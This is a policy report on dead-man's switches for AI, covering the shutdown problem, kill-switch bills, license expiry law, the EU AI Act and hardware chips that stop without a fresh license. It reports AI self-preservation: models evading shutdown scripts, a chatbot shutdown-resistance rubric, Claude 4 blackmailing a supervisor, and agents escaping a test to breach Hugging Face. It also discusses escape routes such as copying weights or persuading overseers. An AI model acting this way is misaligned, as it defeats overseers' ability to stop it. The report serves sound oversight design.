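# Dead-man's switches for AI: systems that stop unless people renew their permission to run

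## Stopping an AI system by order and stopping it by default

A dead-man's switch stops a machine when an expected human signal fails to arrive. Walk-behind lawn mowers in the United States have had one since 1982, and their blades must stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle. A dead-man's switch for an AI system would let the system run for a fixed term, then stop it unless someone with the authority to do so had deliberately renewed its permission.

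Under most proposals for controlling AI, a system runs until someone in authority orders it to stop, and the equipment that carries out the order is called a kill switch. A dead-man's switch can use the same hardware and officials, but it makes stopping the default, so the system stops if nobody decides anything.

Defaults matter because people often fail to decide. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous machines, recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them, which had the markings the law requires. The escalator kept running by default until a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

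An escalator does nothing to discourage people from pressing the button. An AI system might.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is how to build an AI system that pursues its goals competently and still lets people turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates an early version that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. In that version, the system should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break and, as it changes, preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down.

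The usual argument that an AI system is hard to stop is that it cannot finish its task while it is off, so staying on raises its chance of success. Self-preservation is therefore useful for a very wide range of goals, an example of what philosophers call instrumental convergence. The argument assumes only that the system has a goal and some ability to plan, not that it fears death.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the intuition into a theorem. Suppose a shutdown button will be pressed with probability *g* if the system leaves it alone, and the system can lower that probability to *f*. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about the system's preferences, a system that prefers the future it expects with the button unpressed will reliably choose to lower the probability. In a simplified version, if running is worth *U* to the system and shutdown is worth *P*, lowering the probability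 raises the system's expected value by (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*), which is positive whenever *U* exceeds *P*. The theorem also implies that a system that prefers shutdown will try to bring it about.

The theorem doesn't specify how the system lowers the probability. It could cut a wire or send a convincing message to the person who controls the button. *Human Control* (2023) allows for persuasion in its definition of a shutdown problem, which is a chain of causes: *D*₁ → *H* → *D*₂ → *S* → *U*. The system acts (*D*₁), the human gives or withholds the instruction to shut down (*H*), the system decides whether to comply (*D*₂), it is off or still on (*S*), and the human is better or worse off as a result (*U*). Because *D*₁ affects *H*, a system could obey every instruction at *D*₂ and still escape shutdown if its action at *D*₁ ensured that the instruction to shut down never came.

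A chatbot's resistance to its own shutdown can look ordinary in conversation. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a scoring guide for judging it. A reply counts as resistance if the chatbot reargues the decision, bargains for another week, plays on the user's guilt, recruits the user to plead on its behalf, or asks for a backup copy. A fond goodbye or an offer to finish tasks and export data does not count.

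Thorstad doubts that the arguments support conclusions as strong as the ones people draw from them. A system may have several goals, and one of them could be a respect for human wishes that outweighs self-preservation. Thornley's theorem also assumes that the system cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but it drops the food when asked. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request.

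The experiments are mixed too. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but left Grok 4 at 72 percent. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt placed shutdown above every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining either how to shut down or why the request had been made. Much of the resistance therefore looks like confusion about which instruction had priority.

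These models are now more than a year old, and the newer evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Perez describes how, in July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, where 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were evading a test environment and its automated scorer, not a shutdown command, so the case is evidence that agents get around controls but only indirect evidence that they resist being turned off. Designers of stopping rules need only know that some systems sometimes resist, and that talking is one of the easiest ways for them to do so.

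### Stop orders and the AI Kill Switch Act

Engineers can put a kill switch at many points. Examples in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), range from blocking a single network address to disconnecting an entire data center. To match the order to the incident, whoever issues it has to find out where the trouble is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check afterwards that it worked.

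The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. Congress, would give such orders a legal basis. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A July 13 draft posted by Lieu's office would cover AI systems whose training took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. A company that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year would have to maintain the technical ability to stop it from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down altogether.

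Four kinds of incident could lead to an order, provided that they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
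- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions.

A company would have to report an incident within fifteen days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order any of the listed measures, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify the confirmation. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

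The system runs by default until the Secretary orders it to stop. Someone has to notice the incident, and the Secretary has to conclude that it "has occurred". Even then, the Secretary may decide not to order a shutdown. The list of triggers also doesn't clearly cover persuasion. If a system persuades its operators not to give the shutdown instruction, it hasn't interfered with any instruction. Deceiving a monitor might count as concealment, but persuading the operators honestly would probably not meet any of the triggers.

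After the order, the default flips to keeping the system off. A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the petition does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the draft treats the petition as refused and the shutdown stays in force. The company can still go to a federal appeals court within sixty days of the order. This small provision shows that legislators can choose what happens when an official does not respond, and that the sponsors were willing to keep a system off by default once an incident had been found.

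The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, that attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill exempts structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the Congress ended in January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

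*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects to the kill-switch approach altogether. He told NBC that AI systems do not yet seize computers and refuse to be shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. The Hugging Face case partly supports him, since the company's own defenses stopped the intrusion. But Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it, and OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. A regulator with a kill switch would not have known during those days whom to order to stop.

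Stop orders can work quickly when the target is known and the company cooperates. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1. The department relied on export controls because, as Perez notes, no American law specific to AI grants the power to halt a running system.

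AI systems that run until someone stops them are rarely stopped when they cause harm. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of fraud, deepfakes or biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority for it, while cases of physical harm or autonomous agents mostly lacked the technical means. The 80 percent figure is not an estimate of how many harms an expiring permission would have prevented, since many of the incidents involve fakes and scams made with widely available tools.

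### The train driver's device

Railways have long had an alternative. On early electric trains the driver held down a button on the driving switch, and if the driver collapsed and let go, the train stopped. German-influenced railways use a more demanding version, the Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung* or "safety driving circuit". Its common form in Europe works on a cycle:

1. The driver holds down a pedal or button while the train runs.
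2. After at most 30 seconds the driver must briefly release the pressure and then press again, which starts the clock afresh.
3. If the 30 seconds run out with no release, a warning light comes on.
4. If the driver still does not react, a warning tone sounds for a few seconds.
5. After a further short interval without a reaction, the train brakes to a stop.

A related version counts distance traveled as well as time. Drivers must also test the device before using a train, to check that the brakes come on.

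Step 2 includes a release because a dead driver's body can hold a pedal down but can't release it and press it again on time. In 2003, a driver died of a heart attack at the controls of a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney. His slumped body kept the pedal down, and the train derailed.

A stop order depends on someone noticing that the driver is ill, diagnosing the problem and having the authority to stop the train. The Sifa needs none of these steps, but it sometimes stops the train needlessly when a healthy driver is slow to respond. Needless stops usually do little harm on a train. In a chemical plant, Perez observes, an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. An AI system that hospitals or power grids relied on might be more like the plant than the train.

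An AI version of this design would replace the pedal with a permission and the 30 seconds with a term of perhaps weeks or months. It would also need an equivalent of the brake. One proposal is to build the clock into AI chips, which would stop working without a fresh license. The human signal is harder to adapt, because renewing an AI system's permission is supposed to mean that someone has judged the system safe to run for another term. A Sifa checks only that the driver can react. It does not check whether the driver has looked at the track, and some drivers have kept operating the pedal while half asleep.

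People also defeat such devices on purpose. Powerboats have a cord that connects the driver to the engine cut-off, and some boaters fasten it to the boat instead for convenience, which has led to deaths. An office that renewed an AI system's permission automatically would defeat the switch in the same way.

### Switches that strike

Engineers call a dead-man's switch fail-safe if losing the signal brings the machine to a safe state, and fail-deadly if losing the signal sets off harm. A bomb that explodes when the person holding it lets go of a spring-loaded switch is fail-deadly. So is the Soviet Perimeter system, better known in the West as Dead Hand, which can launch nuclear missiles automatically or semi-automatically under certain conditions even if the entire leadership is dead. It is meant as a deterrent, since an enemy gains little by killing the leaders if the missiles will launch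 anyway. A dead-man's switch for AI, as this report uses the term, is fail-safe because a missing human signal stops the system and does nothing else.

An AI system could in principle set up its own fail-deadly switch by arranging for some harm to follow if people shut it down. The closest experimental example is a test of Anthropic's Claude 4, which Thorstad describes. The model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The model would have had to be running to carry out this blackmail. To make the threat fail-deadly, it would have had to schedule the disclosure in advance and keep postponing it while it was running.

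If an AI system threatens to cause harm when it is stopped, making its permission expire by default does not remove the threat, because a lapse would trigger the harm just as a stop order would. Expiry does make things harder for a system that can only use persuasion. A system that runs until someone stops it will keep running if its overseers are confused, divided or slow, but a system whose permission expires needs someone to renew it. It is unclear how much harder this makes persuasion for a capable AI system that has the whole term to make its case. Renewal can also become automatic, as it does for a train driver who moves a foot thousands of times. If officials extend an AI system's permission month after month and nothing goes wrong, they may start renewing it without checking.

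## What counts as affirmative renewal

An affirmative renewal is a deliberate human act that extends a system's permission to run. Silence doesn't count, and neither does a program that extends the permission on a schedule. The renewal also has to matter, which it does only if the system would really stop without it. A dead-man's switch for AI therefore has to meet four conditions:

1. End date: the permission covers a fixed term.
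2. Automatic lapse: the permission ends with the term, and nobody has to revoke it.
3. Human renewal: only a deliberate act by a person who is free to refuse can extend the permission.
4. Automatic stop: once the permission has ended, the system stops, and nobody has to decide to enforce the lapse.

Many American licenses remain valid after the end date they carry, so an end date does not guarantee an automatic lapse. An automatic stop goes further than a lapse. A driver's license becomes invalid on its expiry date, but the car still starts, and its owner can keep driving until a police officer checks. An AI permission that lapsed without stopping the system would leave officials with the same decision they face under a stop order.

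One way to check whether a system has a dead-man's switch is to imagine that everyone responsible for the system stops work tomorrow. If it would shut down at the end of its current term, it has one. If it would keep running, either something other than a person is renewing its permission or nothing stops it when that permission expires.

To renew the permission, a person must know that the act extends it and be able to refuse. A train driver who presses the pedal while half asleep doesn't meet this requirement. An official who signs a renewal without reading it does renew the permission, as does one whom the AI system persuaded to sign, but a signature forged by the system doesn't count. The four conditions guarantee only that a person could have stopped the system by doing nothing.

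### What a renewal rule has to settle

Two rules can both meet the four conditions and still differ in how much a lapse stops and how easily one happens. Whoever writes such a rule has to choose:

- what the permission covers, which could be a chip, a model, an agent, a company or a legal power;
- the term;
- the renewing authority, which is the person or body that can extend the permission;
- the evidence that the renewing authority sees;
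- the state of the system after a lapse;
- the way back, meaning who can restart the system and what they must show first.

What keeps running after a lapse depends on what the permission covers. A model is the trained software, and an agent is a copy of it working on a task with tools such as a web browser. If one agent's permission lapses, the company can start another agent from the same model. If a chip's permission lapses, the model can be run on other chips. If the model's permission lapses, every copy would have to stop, including any that outsiders had downloaded. A license for the whole company avoids the need to track copies, but its lapse would also shut down products that raised no concerns. A legal power, such as a police force's authority to use face recognition, can end on a set date while the software stays installed.

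Choosing what evidence to require is harder for AI than for most licensed things, because the system under review can help produce that evidence. Anthropic publishes periodic reviews of the dangers its Claude models pose. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company defends eight claims about misalignment, meaning goals or conduct that depart from what the developers intended. One claim is that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

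Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes an industry-wide recommendation for when AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Reviewers should then demand very high standards of evidence and consider that the systems may have manipulated that evidence. A renewing authority that sees only what the company and its model supply is in a weak position to refuse renewal.

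After a lapse, the system might lose power altogether or sit idle while its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay safe on disk. If restarting takes one signature, a lapse is a short outage, but if it takes a complete new review, officials who are running late have a strong reason to renew first and examine the system later.

### Arrangements that resemble a dead-man's switch

Several familiar arrangements share some of the four conditions.

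| Arrangement | End date | Automatic lapse | Human renewal | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Yes | Yes | Yes, legislators must re-enact the law | For the legal power, but not for machines |
| Expiring license | Yes | Often, but some licenses continue during a review | Usually | Rarely |
| Recertification | Only if the certificate expires | Only if the certificate expires | Not if a test score is enough | Rarely |
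| Heartbeat signal | Yes, often within seconds | Yes | No, software sends the signal | Yes |
| Approval of single actions | Not for the system | Not for the system | Yes, for each action | The action stops, the system doesn't |

A sunset clause ends a law, power or body on a set date unless legislators re-enact it. The clause meets every condition when the thing that expires is itself a creation of law, because a court will not apply a power that no longer exists. It does not disable the equipment that officials used under that power.

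Recertification, a repeated test or audit, supplies evidence for renewing permission but doesn't grant it. If a company that misses its annual audit receives only a reminder, the audit deadline doesn't limit how long its system can run.

A heartbeat is a signal that one program sends to another at short intervals to show that it is still working. If the signal stops, the receiving machine shuts down or switches to a safe mode. An ordinary license requires a person to decide on renewal, but it doesn't stop the machine by itself. A missed heartbeat does stop the machine, but no person decides to send the signal, so the software would keep sending it even if everyone at the company left for good.

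An automated heartbeat signal can enforce a human decision if the software can send it only while a recent human signature is valid. Suppose an official signs a permission every thirty days, and a server signals the chips every minute while the signature is valid. The signature is then the renewal, the term is thirty days, and the minute-by-minute signal only enforces it. The design fails if the server can keep signaling after the signature expires, or if the AI system can access the official's signing key.

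AI agents commonly ask for approval of single actions. A coding agent might ask before it deletes a file, and if nobody answers, the file stays. Silence blocks the action, as it should under a dead-man's switch, but the agent's permission to run has no expiry date. The agent keeps running after a refusal, and it can ask again in different words.

### Licenses that outlive their end date

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, sets a general rule for renewing licenses. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity has made a "timely and sufficient" application to renew it, the license does not expire until the agency has made a final decision (5 U.S.C. 558(c)). This is a silent extension, a rule that keeps a permission in force past its expiry date while the renewal decision is pending.

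Other rules follow the same pattern. Under *Effect of timely renewal application* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, many holders of nuclear licenses need only apply at least thirty days before expiry, though nuclear power plants and some others have separate rules. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Administrative Procedure Act* has had a silent extension for state licenses since 1977, which isn't limited to continuing activities.

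The rule is fair to license holders, since a factory owner who applied on time shouldn't have to close because an official has a backlog. For an AI system, though, it would defeat the dead-man's switch. A company that filed its paperwork on time could keep its system running past the end of the term for as long as the agency took to decide. Permission would not lapse automatically, because the agency's silence would extend it. The rule would also fail the requirement of human renewal, because the deliberate human act is the applicant's filing, and an applicant is not free to refuse in any useful sense.

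An American agency that issued expiring AI licenses would probably be subject to this rule unless Congress wrote an exception. Section 558(c) does let agencies suspend a license without the usual notice when public health or safety requires it. That power works as a stop order, so an official would again have to notice a danger and act.

Silent extension also rewards delay. The system keeps running until the reviewers reach a decision, so an applicant gains by submitting a file that is slow to read. European pesticide law tries to address this.

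The European Commission approves the active substance in a pesticide for up to ten years at first and can renew the approval for up to fifteen. If an approval is likely to expire before the review is finished, the Commission can extend it temporarily, provided that the applicant did not cause the delay. Each extension requires a new regulation, so an approval expires if the Commission does nothing. Even so, by 2022 the Commission had extended approval five times for the fungicide boscalid, six times for the fungicide dimoxystrobin and four times for the weedkiller glyphosate.

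Three environmental groups asked the Commission to review those extensions, and it refused. On November 19, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the refusals in three cases, including *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025), on glyphosate. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Plant protection products* (2025), the judges held that an extension must be temporary and exceptional, and that the Commission may not grant extensions automatically or systematically. It must examine each case, including whether the applicant contributed to the delay, for example by submitting poor data. The extension must last as long as the review needs, "neither more nor less".

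Pesticide extensions are a harder case than American silent extension because they formally meet the condition of human renewal. Officials deliberately granted each extension and could have let the approval lapse. But they granted it because the review was late, not because they had found the substance safe. A dead-man's switch for AI could fail in the same way if an official signed a short extension at the end of every term because the safety tests weren't ready. The four conditions do not prevent this, so a rule would also have to restrict the grounds for renewal, as the General Court did.

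The judges also rejected the Commission's practice of granting short extensions and repeating them as needed, and required a single period calculated from the circumstances. This is in some tension with the idea that shorter terms are safer. Three one-year extensions give officials three chances to refuse, but this adds little safety if nobody reconsiders the case between extensions.

The judgments may not have changed much. PAN Europe reports in *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* that the Commission has kept proposing extensions since the ruling. PAN Europe brought the dimoxystrobin case, so it is not a neutral observer. It also says the EU eventually declined to renew dimoxystrobin, by its count ten years too late.

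### Two proposals for AI

A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI, has argued that safety researchers neglect "dead-switches", which fire unless people check in and confirm that all is well. A dead-switch doesn't require anyone to recognize the threat, whereas a tripwire fires when a monitor sees a particular warning sign and may never fire if the danger takes an unexpected form.

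The simplest version is a mechanical timer that cuts power to a cluster of AI chips unless an operator resets it. A more elaborate version uses encryption to lock a model's processing and memory during training unless people with access reset the switch within a week, leaving on only what is needed to protect the weights. If an AI system seized control of a company's computers, those people would be unable or unwilling to reset the switch, so the takeover would, in theory, end within a week.

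The contributor also thinks that dead-man's switches would be easier to win support for than most safety measures. Executives and investors who trust their systems don't expect the switch to fire, and if it fires by mistake they can reset it. Railways and nuclear plants already use such devices.

The weekly lock meets all four conditions, as long as a person resets it and the system can't. Two other examples in the same proposal do not. In one, the switch cuts off ordinary users when there are enough signs that a model is going wrong. In the other, an AI company must stop and undergo an audit if an incident from an agreed list occurs. Both are triggered by evidence of trouble, so by the contributor's own distinction they are tripwires. The audit rule may be easier to pass into law, since companies might accept a penalty for incidents they don't expect, but it lets them keep running by default.

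Among other objections, commenters said that a dead-man's switch leaves the underlying problem unsolved and that a superintelligent system could defeat it. The contributor agreed about superintelligence and limited the proposal to the weaker systems that come before it, arguing that present systems can't hide all of their deception. That limit is reasonable, but it means the switch is less reliable for more capable systems, where people need it more.

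Another commenter pointed out that a physical switch stops a model only on the hardware that has the switch. For the switch to work, the company must keep the weights private, and the model must not copy itself elsewhere or persuade anyone to copy it. The commenter argued that if people could guarantee all that, they would probably have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, and would not need the switch. Someone replied that cutting off most of the chips in one data center would weaken the model immediately. That doesn't answer the objection, because copying weights takes storage and a network connection more than processors, and a system that planned to escape could copy itself before the timer ran out.

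The objection also goes too far, however, because a company could keep a model's weights secure without managing to give the model good goals. It does show that a switch on the chips depends on security around the weights. A regulator who licensed only the chips would need to know where every copy of the model was and whether the machines there had the switch.

Another commenter worried that someone with the power to withhold renewal could blackmail an AI system by threatening to shut it down unless it did them favors. The usual worry is that an AI would blackmail people. The commenter thought this unlikely, since several people with access might have to collude, but still worried about a single respected handler. Someone replied that blackmail was worth considering and mentioned workarounds without naming any. One would be to require more than one signature for a renewal, which would also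 help against a system that tries to persuade one official.

The other proposal focuses more on the permission than on the stopping mechanism. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Safety audits describe a system, but nobody issues a document that establishes whether it may run in a particular hospital for a particular purpose. Saparning would therefore license each deployment, meaning the model together with its data, the actions it can take, the role of humans in its operation, its shutdown controls and its intended use.

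An assessment produces five scores from 0 to 100: *R* for risk, *A* for alignment, *E* for effects on third parties, *C* for control and *T* for auditability. The usual rule approves the deployment only if

min(*R*, *A*, *E*, *C*, *T*) ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that the jurisdiction sets for that use. Suppose the threshold is 70 and the scores are 90, 85, 80, 55 and 95. The average is 81, but the score for control is only 55, so the system fails. In safety-critical uses the test is stricter, and the lower end of each score's margin of error must also clear the threshold. The rule makes sense only if a high risk score means low risk, although Saparning defines the risk score as the likelihood and severity of harm.

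A system that passes gets a digitally signed certificate with an expiration date. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check it by computer, much as a browser checks a website's security certificate. Authorities could also suspend or revoke the certificate after an incident.

The certificate has an end date and appears to lapse automatically, but it is doubtful whether a human has to renew it. The threshold rule is a calculation, and a person must be involved only if the policy sends a case with missing evidence to human review. Saparning also doesn't specify how long the term lasts or how renewal works. If software could collect fresh evidence, recompute the scores and issue a new certificate, this would be a sophisticated heartbeat signal. Requiring a named official's signature would fix that.

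The certificate also doesn't provide an automatic stop. Saparning relies on insurers to refuse to cover a deployment without a valid certificate, which would make running it illegal and unprofitable. This could work well for a hospital, which can't risk operating uninsured. It would do little to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, or an operator who didn't care about insurance.

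### AI rules in late 2026

Anthropic's policy is the best-known case of an AI company restricting itself, and the company loosened it in February 2026. An earlier version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the old policy included a commitment to pause development. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

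Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company paused while its competitors went ahead, the company with the weakest protections would set the pace. The lead developer of the new version adds in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always have revised the old commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, and acknowledges that the company had let people believe it was more firmly bound.

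In place of the commitment, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts write the report, and the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors would pose anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report too. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should, as it made explicit in April 2026.

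A recurring report that ends in an executive decision is only a little like a renewal, because the reporting procedure doesn't make a model's permission expire if the report is late or the executives don't decide. The models keep running by default. The policy therefore has no end date, and so no automatic lapse or automatic stop. The old commitment had stronger conditions for going ahead, but it also set no date on which a model Anthropic had already released would need fresh approval.

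Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models every three months, but missing the deadline did not automatically stop them. One round finished three days late, according to the company's published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that the delay had produced better tests and posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That may have been sensible, but under a dead-man's switch the models would have stopped at the deadline, and someone would have had to explain why they should be turned back on.

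Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. This delay ends unless someone extends it, whereas under a dead-man's switch the model's permission to run would end unless someone extended it.

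The EU's AI Act comes closer because it has certificates that expire. For some high-risk systems, a notified body, which is an independent testing organization designated by a government, must check the system and issue a certificate. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the current text of Article 44, which limits certificates to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers and four years for AI in a list of sensitive uses. The provider can ask for an extension of up to the same length, but this requires a re-assessment under the normal procedures.

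Article 44 meets three of the four conditions. The certificate has an end date, the article contains no silent extension like the American one, and a notified body has to re-assess the system, which is a stronger requirement than a signature. The article lacks the fourth condition, an automatic stop. If the certificate for a face-recognition system expired, the software would keep matching faces until its provider withdrew it or an authority intervened.

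The certificates also don't cover every system. In the list of sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently need assessment by a notified body, and providers of most others assess their own systems. A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment even if the certificate has years to run, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 44 doesn't apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, but they need no certificate that could expire.

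The re-assessment has not had a chance to work either. The amending regulation left Article 44 unchanged. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. But the text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones the requirements that certified systems are supposed to meet until December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Even then, a certificate with the maximum term would not come up for renewal until the 2030s.

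Under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, a national authority can, for exceptional reasons such as public security, let a high-risk system operate without the certificate for a limited period while its assessment is completed. The authority tells the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within fifteen days, the Act treats the authorization as justified. A person must therefore decide to grant the authorization, but it can pass the European check without anyone replying.

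The same article has a stricter provision for police and civil protection authorities. In an emergency, they can start using a system first and ask for authorization during or after the use. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. This rule applies only after a refusal, and the article sets no deadline after which a missing answer counts as one.

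Member states must also have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised program for testing AI, in operation by August 2, 2027. A sandbox lasts for a limited time, under a plan that the provider and the authorities agree on. The time limit applies to the testing, and the system is expected to go on the market afterward.

The AI Act's certificates, emergency authorizations and sandboxes each fail at least one of the four conditions, as does Anthropic's policy. The AI Kill Switch Act would also fail if Congress passed it, because it leaves systems running until an official issues an order. Some local rule might meet all four. Permits for self-driving cars, for instance, differ from place to place, and a permit that disabled the cars when it expired would qualify. Among the broader rules, Article 44 comes closest, but a law can only end a certificate's validity. The software will keep running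 unless its operator obeys or something in the machine enforces the expiry date.

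## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

One way to enforce an expiry date is to build it into the hardware. Large AI models run on specialized processors, called AI accelerators or AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Since about 2022, researchers have proposed chips that compute only while they hold a recent digital license, a short coded message from a regulator or other authority. This license is separate from the export license a company may need to ship a chip abroad.

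### Why an "off" signal is not enough

If a government required receivers in chips so that it could shut them down remotely, whoever held the chips could block the shutdown message by unplugging the network or shielding the room. A digital signature would prove that the message came from the government, but it wouldn't stop the holder from blocking it.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues for a dead-man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in unknown places. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, say a remote off-switch can work reliably only by withholding renewal, because the device's owner "ultimately controls what information reaches" it.

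Under a licensing scheme, a holder who blocks messages to a chip also blocks the licences it needs to run. To keep the chip running, the holder would have to forge a licence, which public-key cryptography prevents. A private key creates the signatures, and the chip checks them with a matching public key that can't create any. The chip needs only the public key, so taking the chip apart reveals nothing that would help a forger.

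An AI system that controls the data center's network could intercept a shutdown message as easily as a thief could. But to keep licensed chips running, it would need the private key, or it would have to persuade the people who control the key to sign a new licence.

### Programs that die by default

The principle is older than AI chips. In the 2000s the computer scientist Roy Sterritt developed what he called apoptotic computing, after apoptosis, the programmed death of unwanted cells in the body. A program built this way destroys itself unless it keeps receiving a signal to stay alive, so no one has to find it if it goes astray or loses contact with its owner. The signal doesn't have to come from a person, so the principle alone doesn't ensure that people renew the program's permission to run.

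The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a similar idea for AI hardware in a 2022 post, *Crypto-fed Computation*. AI chips would need a steady stream of cryptographic keys, and without it they would run at a small fraction of their normal capability or stop entirely. Whoever supplied the keys could also meter the chips' use, because they would know how many keys went where.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a version called a "crypto drip", which it credits to Aguirre. A regulator would issue digital tokens to a project whose safety it had approved, and the project would spread them across its chips. If the tokens expired after a short time, the regulator could shut down every system that depended on them by halting the supply. The paper also suggests giving AI software an expiration date, after which approved hardware with a built-in clock would not run it.

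They compare the tokens to a precaution in biology. Scientists breed some dangerous bacteria to need a chemical that doesn't occur outside the laboratory, so that any that escape soon die. The comparison works only if an escaped AI model couldn't run without tokens. Today it could run on ordinary chips, which don't require them, so the scheme depends on how many of the world's powerful chips have the lock.

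### A lock made of thousands of small locks

Petrie's 2025 paper turns the principle into a circuit design. Each AI chip would contain thousands of separate "security blocks". Every block would control some small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would go through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the block will not do its part of the work.
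2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses its private key to sign that particular nonce. The result is the license.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit. If the signature is valid and matches the nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
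5. Each operation that the block authorizes reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls until a new license arrives.

The nonce is a 128-bit random number. Each licence is valid for only one nonce, so an owner cannot reuse a licence. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce would match an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

Most of each block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. It takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, at about four transistors a gate, and Petrie rounds the whole block to 40,000 transistors. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion. Ten thousand blocks would therefore take up

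(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

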